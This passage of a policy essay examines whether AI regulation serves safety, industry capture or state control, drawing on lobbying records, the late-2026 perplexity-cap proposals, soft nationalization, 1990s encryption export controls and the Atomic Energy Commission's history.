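The counts reflect which channels experts thought of, not how much each one changed any law. Experts can see a public lobbying campaign more easily than flattery over dinner, so the less visible channels may matter more than their place in the table suggests.

Spending is easier to track. Yew and Judge cite a finding that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The French lab Mistral lobbied over the EU's AI Act. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, an American political action committee (PAC), a body that raises money to influence elections. It reported raising $125 million that year. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes it as lobbying for policies friendly to the AI industry, and names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,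 as its biggest donor. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

These sums show that people in the industry think elections matter to them, but not that they got what they paid for. Even companies with access can be disappointed, as several were when Trump cancelled the signing ceremony in May 2026.

### OpenAI's changing position

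Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". He suggested a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke the licences. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress objected on behalf of the state's innovation economy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

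OpenAI then moved further from licensing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to give companies relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released powerful AI would be "disastrous", the Washington Post reported.

The AI Now Institute takes this as evidence that the industry's support for regulation was superficial and faded once political power shifted towards deregulation. Stigler's theory could also explain the change. In 2023 OpenAI was the clear leader, so a licensing requirement might have protected its position. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a foreign rival could nearly match it, and an American licensing requirement would have slowed OpenAI more than DeepSeek.

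OpenAI says in its defence that it objected to state rules and badly designed ones, and its later conduct partly supports this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI would hardly have proposed this if it wanted no rules at all, but it might well have preferred one familiar set of rules to fifty if it expected to be regulated anyway.

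A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that they also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. That is closer to Altman's position in 2023 than to his position in 2025.

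### Safety work as an argument against law

Companies can also use safety measures to discourage legislation. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing services dealt with copyright law. Wu distinguished technologies that help a company avoid an existing law from those that help it change what the law will be.

Encryption can serve the first purpose. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used it to match online advertising with purchases in shops without revealing their customers' details to each other. This protected privacy, but it also supported an argument that the data was no longer personal and that privacy law did not apply.

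Tests of dangerous capabilities can serve the regulated industry. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that the science of risk evaluation was "nascent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Labs meanwhile present the same tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches a given level of capability. Yew and Judge think the two claims reinforce each other, because labs can argue that the tests are good enough for self-regulation but so new that the state should fund more research before it legislates.

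The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because a lab can change an internal threshold in a week when a test turns out to be wrong, while a legislature may need years. The argument from immaturity was also true in 2023, whoever gained from it. Yew and Judge describe how a safety practice can affect regulation. They do not claim that the technologies fail or that companies are lying about their reasons, and their account leaves open whether legislators would have passed stronger laws without the practice.

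The argument that safety rules serve the regulated industry is strongest where a company asked for a specific exemption. In 2021 Google urged the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that such software was important for innovation, and the final act largely did so. But universities and small developers also benefited, and some wanted the exemption for their own reasons.

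### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on their industry's most advanced products, including their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported Pachocki's suggestion that labs use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A model that gives the correct next word a geometric average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

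On 30 November Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

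Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity. The limit would ignore reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so it would miss much of what makes models capable. Labs could easily game it. It would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

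Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the first drawback matters. He compared open-weight models with the same perplexity but different release dates, using an index that combines many capability tests. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading labs' unpublished models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would slow progress less if labs spent the savings on reinforcement learning.

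An economist of Stigler's school would ask who gains from a cap at the frontier. Such a cap is poorly suited to keeping out newcomers, because a start-up far below the limit is unrestricted and gets time to catch up. It could still protect the leaders from being overtaken, because a rival with a better method could catch up with them but not pass them until everyone was allowed to advance. A lab would like this arrangement if it feared losing either its lead or control of its models.

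Anthropic's objections are open to the same suspicion. If its advantage came mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training and the one perplexity measures, it would have a commercial reason to dislike the cap. That would not make Kaplan's technical points any less correct. To judge motives, an outsider would need to know where each lab expected to rank with and without the cap, and the labs know this far better than anyone else.

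A lab's willingness to accept a disadvantage says more about its sincerity. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage and thanked the company. It is still small compared with the disadvantage of delaying a finished model. Better evidence would be a lab proposing a limit low enough to delay its own next release, having outsiders do the measuring, and keeping to the limit even after a rival broke it.

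Companies would have reason to ask the state to enforce an agreement whether they wanted to restrict competition or limit dangerous AI, so the request would be weaker evidence of their motive than it might seem. Stigler thought that agreements to restrict competition often need state coercion to hold, since each firm gains by cheating. Agreements to limit dangerous AI have the same weakness. Ball also notes that labs sharing safety information directly could break competition law, so they may need to share it through a government or another third party.

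Political donations may distinguish them better. Brockman signed the November proposal and was, in April, the biggest donor to Leading the Future. He could want light regulation of ordinary AI products and strict limits on superintelligence without contradicting himself. If he does, we would expect him to support candidates who would write those limits into law and oppose those who would not.

### What would prove capture

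Accusations of capture are easy to make, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a standard of proof for them in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic should first say what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute. The critic should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the critic should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

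The defeat of SB 1047 meets only part of this standard. Companies openly lobbied against the bill, so their intent and action are clear, and they got the veto they had asked for. But people who took AI risk seriously disagreed about whether the bill served the public, and Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that the bill judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53. Someone who thinks SB 1047 was a good bill can call the veto a victory for industry, but would need more evidence to show that lobbying caused it.

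Carpenter had already argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that established firms can do better even under a regulator who favours nobody. His main example was drug approval, where the regulator is unsure whether each product is safe and learns more by waiting, but patients press for a decision. Firms that the regulator knows well, or that were first to offer a treatment, may get faster approval for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

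A simple example using Bayes's rule reproduces the effect. Suppose a regulator approves an AI model once it is 95% sure that the model is safe, which means odds of 19:1. A safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, and the tests are independent. A lab whose earlier models behaved well starts at 9:1, and one passed test takes it to 27:1. An unknown lab starts at 1:1 and needs three passed tests to reach 27:1. The newcomer waits three times as long, although the regulator applied the same standard to both. To establish favoritism, a critic would have to show that the established lab received more trust than its record justified.

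The labs' disagreements also don't fit a simple theory of capture. Peltzman's model treats the industry as having a single profit, but Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have funded groups with opposing aims. Callander thinks such splits help the public, because rivals may expose each other's weaknesses to officials and stop the industry from acting as a bloc. But each side may still want rules that suit its own business. In Stigler's example, railways and hauliers disagreed about rules for lorries, and the public gained little when the railways won.

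Voters may be a stronger check. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), by the polling centre AP-NORC, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In the numerical example above, doubling voters' weight and keeping w at 1 would raise the standard from 4 to 5, closer to the public's ideal of 6.

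Opinion has that effect only if it changes votes. Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, argues that politicians can ignore people who dislike a policy but would vote the same way regardless. Even if a poll finds that many people hold a view, organised groups determine how much a politician loses by ignoring them. The 64% also may not agree on a remedy. A voter worried about jobs, for example, may have little interest in a test for misalignment.

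## Why a state may seek control without making AI safer

Stigler's theory can more easily explain why a company gets a rule it asked for than why officials would punish one of their country's leading companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that Sam Altman announced a deal that evening to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network.

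Regulatory capture would give firms the rules they ask for, but officials who mainly want control would punish a firm that defied them, however much it spent on lobbying. Both can happen at once, since officials may reward an obedient firm with the rule it lobbied for. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a powerful firm refuses to cooperate. Kristian Stout, an innovation scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), feared that the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order might favour established labs or give future administrations too much leverage over them.

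State control of AI may reduce danger, but a government can also want it to gather intelligence, equip its armed forces, or have technology it can offer to allies and withhold from rivals.

### Chokepoints

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments gain power from networks that companies built for profit. Newcomers tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub has power over everyone who depends on it.

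Banks set up SWIFT, the messaging service they use to arrange international payments, as a cooperative in 1973. They did so partly to avoid relying on a competitor, the New York bank that later became Citibank, which was building its own system. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries had come to depend on SWIFT.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or it can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that allow the state to exploit it. In 2019 they judged that the United States and its allies could do both with financial messages. On the internet, they judged that the United States could monitor traffic through American hubs but had no domestic institutions for cutting other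 states off.

Frontier AI has hubs too, because most users reach the best models through computers that a few American labs control. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, whereas a lab can monitor, weaken or withdraw a hosted model at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American power over foreign access to these models with Iran's power over the Strait of Hormuz. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that export law can give Washington the kind of authority it lacked over the internet.

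The Chicago article predicts that Washington will give different allies different versions of the same systems, making access a benefit it can grant or withdraw. This could reduce risk if officials ranked countries by how well they kept models from thieves and criminals, but ranking them by trade concessions would give Washington control without making anyone safer.

A chokepoint gives a state less power when buyers have substitutes. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory, and Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes AI models as basically commodities, with free Chinese and open-source versions only months behind. If that is right, Washington's power to cut people off lasts only months before it must be renewed. Using that power may also increase danger. CEPA, a think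 tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a foreign customer who loses access may switch to a system that is easier to misuse.

### The "Chokepoint State"

The Just Security essay of June 2026 applies this theory inside the United States. It argues that the second Trump administration increasingly organises government around chokepoints, which it uses to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The essay's example from outside technology is the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations.

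Under Trump's June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. If a lab takes part, the government gets access to a covered model for 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan. The lab and the government then choose "trusted partners" who can use the model early. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access lasts. Under the essay's most ambitious interpretation, some models might never reach the public.

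Labs might accept this control because it protects their lead. A large lab with allies in the White House could gain more from officials' discretion than from a statute that treats everyone alike. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order had no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. In this account, state control and regulatory capture support each other because the state gains control while a few insiders gain protection from competition.

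Much of the same procedure would make sense to someone who cared only about danger. If a model can find flaws in software, the companies that maintain the software should have it before criminals do, and publishing the benchmark might help attackers. Concern about danger does not explain why there are no criteria for choosing partners and no time limit. Haste might explain both, since the order left the details to agencies, and even by the essay's account the whole scheme may come to nothing. How officials choose partners will be better evidence of their motives than the text of the order.

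### Soft nationalization

Nationalization normally means that the state takes ownership of an industry. *Soft Nationalization*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, predicted that Washington would gradually take control of AI labs without buying them. It called a government takeover like the wartime Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with over $1 trillion in private funding. It listed thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from light supervision to near-direct control, and predicted that officials would use more of them as national security concerns grew.

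| Lever in the forecast | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports on model development | Biden required them in 2023; Trump rescinded his order in 2025 |
| Early government access to models | Trump's June 2026 order made it available on a voluntary basis |
| Limits on who may be a customer | Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| Government contracts | The Pentagon awarded four labs contracts worth up to $200 million each |
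| Government shareholding | Trump and Altman both raised the idea |
| Full acquisition | A draft Senate bill mentioned "potential nationalization" of superintelligence |

Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A month later, Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that Altman had suggested giving American public funds 5% of each leading AI company. Shareholding can serve very different ends. The article on Schneier on Security calls for the state to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail financially and run them as national laboratories under democratic control.

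The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concluded in June 2026 that soft nationalization was already under way. It predicts that officials will first demand information, then set conditions on releases, and then integrate labs into military and intelligence work. That last stage has partly begun, since Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. Outright seizure would probably require a crisis, or a model so capable that leaders found private control intolerable. The Chicago article is more cautious, calling Washington's control "indirect and incomplete".

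The forecast got the direction right, but that was fairly easy because Biden had already restricted chip exports and required reports from labs before it appeared. The label is also very broad. One reader objected that government contracts and some oversight, which most American industries live with, should not count as nationalization of any kind. Under the forecast, control would grow step by step, but Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule, and Commerce dropped its restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks.

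A riskier prediction in the same essay was that Washington would not slow frontier development unless an international agreement also bound China. The June controls fit this prediction, because they restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one. This supports the middle form of the claim about AI regulation, that governments act on danger when doing so also serves growth or control. The list of levers is weaker support, because a safety regulator would also want several of them, including incident reports and inspectors inside the labs.

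### Maxwell Tabarrok's case against AI regulation

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok gives five reasons why a government with such powers would fail to use them against danger, and concludes that people who fear AI should not want governments to have more influence over it.

Tabarrok's first reason is that politicians serve short terms. Today's officials lose little from a disaster that comes after the next election, and he cites public debt and climate change as burdens that governments have happily left to later generations. One commenter replied that companies look no further ahead than the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last season, because worn-out land would sell for less, and that a company's share price likewise reflects its distant future.

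That works for damage to the farmer's own land but not for damage to his neighbours'. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion. The shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so their expected loss is $5 billion, or 0.5% of the world's. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he doubts that governments would improve them.

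He also argues that most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders, so each government would ignore that part of the harm. This shows that governments will do too little, but not that they will do nothing. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of over three million Americans, which should alarm even a president who cares only about Americans. Policy can also do good abroad by accident. Another commenter pointed to German spending on solar research in the early 2000s, which helped the climate worldwide even though German energy policy overall was poor.

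Tabarrok's strongest premise is military rivalry. He writes that governments strictly regulated nuclear technology, yet raced each other to build bombs while civilian nuclear power stagnated. He expects them to restrain private AI in the same way while they keep arming themselves with it, so the most dystopian uses would advance faster relative to the rest. David Mathers replied that restricting labs and arming the military are separate decisions, since a government could leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI. He added that because companies do much of the basic research, rules that slow them would slow military AI too.

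Mathers's second point partly undermines his first. If military AI depends on commercial labs, generals have a reason to oppose any rule that slows those labs, so the two decisions are politically linked even if they are logically separate. But Tabarrok's conclusion does not follow from his premise. If a law halved the pace of civilian AI development and left military AI unchanged, military uses would make up a larger share of the total without becoming more dangerous.

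Organised interests are the fourth obstacle. Tabarrok quotes a summary of a 2023 Senate hearing at which Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. This is Stigler's logic of concentrated gains, applied to newspapers and musicians. People who worry about catastrophe can also organise, and their withdrawal would not stop the music industry from lobbying senators. The commenter who mentioned German solar research thought that such people already compete with selfish lobbies over the details of AI policy.

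Tabarrok warns that successful advocacy can end up serving other purposes. When Altman testified in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman had perhaps meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Ars Technica's June 2026 headline, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, suggests a more damaging case. The Cairo Review says that when lab leaders compare AI to weapons, they strengthen the argument for treating their products as weapons.

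Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The environmental movement of the 1970s won this and other strong laws that often hindered the government itself, so the state had no obvious motive to want them. Yet Tabarrok says NEPA now obstructs the clean energy that environmentalists favour. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Many proposals for AI would require permits for models much as NEPA does for construction, so he expects similar results.

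NEPA requires an agency to study the harm a project would do but not to choose the least harmful option, so approval can depend on the paperwork rather than on how much the project would pollute. The example is therefore a good warning against AI licences that depend on submitting documents, but a poorer guide to rules that set a result, such as a ban on releasing models that give usable instructions for a biological weapon.

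### Rules that suit organisations the state already knows

Large organisations can benefit from regulation without lobbying for it. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn illustrates this with an invented story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, in which a new federal agency must approve large uses of computing power. The agency repeatedly refuses a small group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally, while approving huge requests from the leading labs and from arms companies such as Lockheed Martin.

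In the story, the agency's forms suit the kinds of request that large companies make, and officials have dealt with those companies for years and regard them as national assets. Nobody bribes or persuades an official. One member of the small group protests that the agency exists to prevent extinction. A colleague replies that he is assuming the agency will pursue a goal because people built it for that purpose, a mistake he would never make about an AI.

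These stories are not evidence, and 1a3orn presents them as patterns rather than forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. The officials in this story favour firms whose paperwork they understand, though understanding it doesn't help them judge danger. Drug companies that a regulator knows well have a similar advantage, as Carpenter argued, but a good record can justify theirs.

An exemption for small safety experiments would solve the problem in the story, but 1a3orn asks readers who think of such a fix to consider whether it would fail in the same way. It might, because someone has to decide which experiments qualify. A rule that applied only above a published amount of computing power would leave officials less to decide, but it would miss dangerous work below that threshold.

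### Whether to advocate regulation anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo did not dispute that regulation often misfires, but he thought people had to try because he expected even greater danger without rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Richard Ngo objected that people who think disaster is nearly certain should remember that they may be wrong, and avoid drastic steps that would do great harm if they are. Kokotajlo answered that the same logic would rule out surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

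Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely disaster is. Suppose a law would remove a fifth of the existing risk of catastrophe from AI but add 5 percentage points of new risk, because officials might abuse the technology or handle it incompetently. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% would expect the law to lower the total to 69%, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect the total to rise to 13%. The law is worth having only if the existing risk is above 25%. Evidence about how well governments behave could settle the disagreement only if it changed one of these numbers.

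The content of the law matters as much. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was that labs tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and publish their reasons for believing those systems will behave as intended. This would give officials little discretion to trade for favours. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run. It would concentrate control more than anything Washington has tried, and its safety would depend heavily on who held the votes.

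Even if all the premises in Tabarrok's essay were true, they would show only that AI regulation will probably go badly by default. The commenter tlevin, a former libertarian, pointed out that this is a different claim from "advocating any particular regulation does harm". Other people will push for bad rules whether or not an advocate takes part, so the advocate's choice is seldom between a good law and no law.

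Tabarrok replied that even specific advocacy has side effects, because fear of AI builds support for every bill that mentions AI. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to weigh a campaign's likely benefits against its likely harms rather than to stay silent. If a campaign raises the chance of a good rule by 5 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by 2, it does net harm only if the bad rule would do more than 2.5 times as much damage as the good rule would prevent. His argument is strong against general demands that government do something about AI, which Kokotajlo did not support either, but much weaker against a narrow rule with published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date.

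*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating for now and build the capacity to regulate competently later. This would address the complaint that officials know too little. But the expertise and access that a competent regulator needs would also help a government that wants control, so such a plan needs limits on how officials may use them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

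The American government tried to control encryption long enough ago that we can now judge the results. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to the preface of *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the government needed good encryption for its own secrets, but widespread use by others would damage intelligence gathering.

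The law treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Officials had placed it on the Munitions List alongside bombs and flamethrowers, according to the encyclopedia article *Bernstein v. United States*, and companies needed the State Department's approval to sell it abroad. For much of the decade they could easily get approval only for weak products, typically ones with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tested 100 million a second would try them all in about three hours. The same computer would need some 10²³ years for a 128-bit key. The limit kept messages readable for anyone with a fast enough computer, including American intelligence agencies, and did nothing to make a product safer for its user.

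In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would build the chip into telephones, where it would encrypt calls much more strongly than a 40-bit key could. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes escrow proposals as an effort to reconcile information security with the needs of law enforcement and, to a lesser extent, national security.

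Escrow had a real safety purpose, since wiretaps help police catch dangerous people. But it exposed honest users to anyone who stole or misused the stored keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also showed that a determined user could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access, and the people police most wanted to wiretap had the strongest reason to learn how.

*Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* lists the administration's commitment not to seek to restrict encryption within the United States. But companies wanted to export strong encryption products, so export licences gave the government influence over products that it had no law to regulate at home. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996) that officials had spent three years using the companies'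 wish to export as a way to impose escrow.

The study for Congress opposed this policy. After two years' work, its committee of 16 found that export controls were damaging the American technology industry and should be relaxed as soon as possible, Tech Monitor reported. The committee opposed pushing escrow aggressively but accepted pilot projects, and it warned that foreign competitors would meet the demand that American companies could not. Its chairman, the law professor Kenneth Dam, also defended good encryption as a way to reduce risk. He said in his *Opening Statement* (1996) that without proper safeguards, criminals and corporate spies might get at people's medical records and financial transactions.

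Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was trying to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He submitted the code and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992, and officials told him that he needed a licence, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that about the only way to get a court to review such a decision was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right. Bernstein claimed that source code was speech, and a district court agreed in 1996. That December Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well.

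Bernstein won again on 6 May 1999, when a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication (Barnes Richardson, *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*, 2003). The judges objected to officials' boundless discretion and to the lack of prompt decisions and judicial review (LexPlug, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). One would expect these features in a licensing scheme that serves control. But the court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

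In January 2000, before the larger panel could rule, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review. A legal casenote, *First Amendment Freedoms*, credits Bernstein's case with helping opponents of the controls win. Pressure from industry probably mattered at least as much, because online shopping was growing fast and needed strong encryption. Officials relaxed the controls when keeping them had become expensive for American companies and risky in court, and nothing suggests they had stopped worrying about losing access to intelligence.

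The controls probably helped American intelligence agencies read more foreign messages, and may have protected some people from attacks, though nobody outside government can say how many. Foreign customers of American software were less safe, and so were Americans whenever a company sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. Criminals and hostile governments could look for strong encryption elsewhere. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak "export-grade" keys, which were still in their software fifteen years after the rules changed.

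A government could keep control of AI for longer than it kept control of encryption. Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, without a data centre, and anyone who had the code could copy it for free, so officials had no central place to cut off access. Frontier models run on the computers of a few companies, and officials can order those companies to deny people access. Once a lab or a thief publishes a model for anyone to download, export rules will be about as ineffective as they were for Snuffle.

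## Agencies told both to promote and to police an industry

In 1996 Clinton moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, whose legal duties include promoting American trade. Officials in that same department then decided whether an encryption product was too dangerous to export.

A dual mandate to promote and police an industry differs from regulatory capture because the legislature creates the conflict. The agency can put promotion ahead of safety even if no company lobbies it and every official is honest.

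### Why promotion tends to win

Promoting an industry quickly produces results that anyone can count, such as leases sold, reactors ordered and dollars collected, but nobody can count the accidents an agency prevents.

Suppose that good inspection halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. Over a four-year term, an agency director who pays for good inspection has a 96% chance of avoiding disaster, and one who doesn't has a 92% chance. By Bayes's rule, a clean record raises the odds that the director paid for good inspection by only about 4%, whereas legislators can easily see which director sold more leases.

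Within such an agency, money and career rewards tend to go to the staff who promote the industry. A manager can justify hiring more leasing staff by promising revenue by next year, but can justify hiring more inspectors only by describing a disaster that may never come. After each year without a disaster, the agency seems to have enough inspectors, and ambitious employees learn that their superiors notice leasing more than inspection.

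*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral thesis in public policy, raises a difficulty for this account. Scholars of public administration have long held that agencies with vague or conflicting goals perform worse, and some advise such agencies to concentrate on one goal. But this research makes few predictions about which goal an agency will choose, and in principle an agency could neglect promotion rather than policing. The difference in visibility could explain why policing is neglected, but only in quiet times. After a disaster, accidents become an agency's most visible result, so the same agency would probably turn cautious.

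### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme, including weapons, from 1946. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the AEC both to encourage private companies to use it and to protect the public from radiation. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, reports that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, and that officials wanted to develop it mostly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would pull ahead and America would lose prestige.

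The AEC soon had to choose between promoting nuclear power and policing it. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts advised that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, before the AEC had decided on the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

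The commissioners approved construction on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted they would not ordinarily have done so, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". The company still had to settle the safety questions before it could get a licence to operate, so the decision was less reckless than it sounds. But the AEC refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor. In October 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but there was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

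By then utilities were rushing to buy more conventional reactors, ordering four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The new reactors were also several times larger than any that engineers had run.

Size mattered because a large reactor that lost its cooling water could melt its core, and the melted fuel might break through the containment building meant to keep radiation in. After an AEC task force accepted this in 1967, public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Engineers had done little to test such systems. The AEC diverted money from a planned reactor for testing them to fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and expert panel.

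In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. Nobody had predicted this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

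The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It decided to issue interim rules for emergency cooling before its own study was complete, and published them in June 1971. The rules would require some plants to run at lower temperatures and produce less power, but critics still called them vague, and scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of those doubts.

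The AEC then held public hearings on 135 days over a year and a half, starting in early 1972, and they produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one, so the AEC's technical judgement held up better than its reputation did. Its haste and secrecy are the best evidence that promoting nuclear power was distorting its work. The tests had become known just as utilities were demanding faster licences and the chairman was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor.

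A dispute about rivers shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency lacks authority or doesn't want it. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish. The AEC told critics that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it authority over the warm water unless the bills set the same conditions for coal plants, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. Asking for equal treatment was reasonable, but it also fit the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power.

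The AEC began to change before Congress changed its mandate. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told an industry audience that October not to expect the agency to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles". Despite protests from utilities, he also accepted a court ruling that the AEC must take a broader view of environmental harm.

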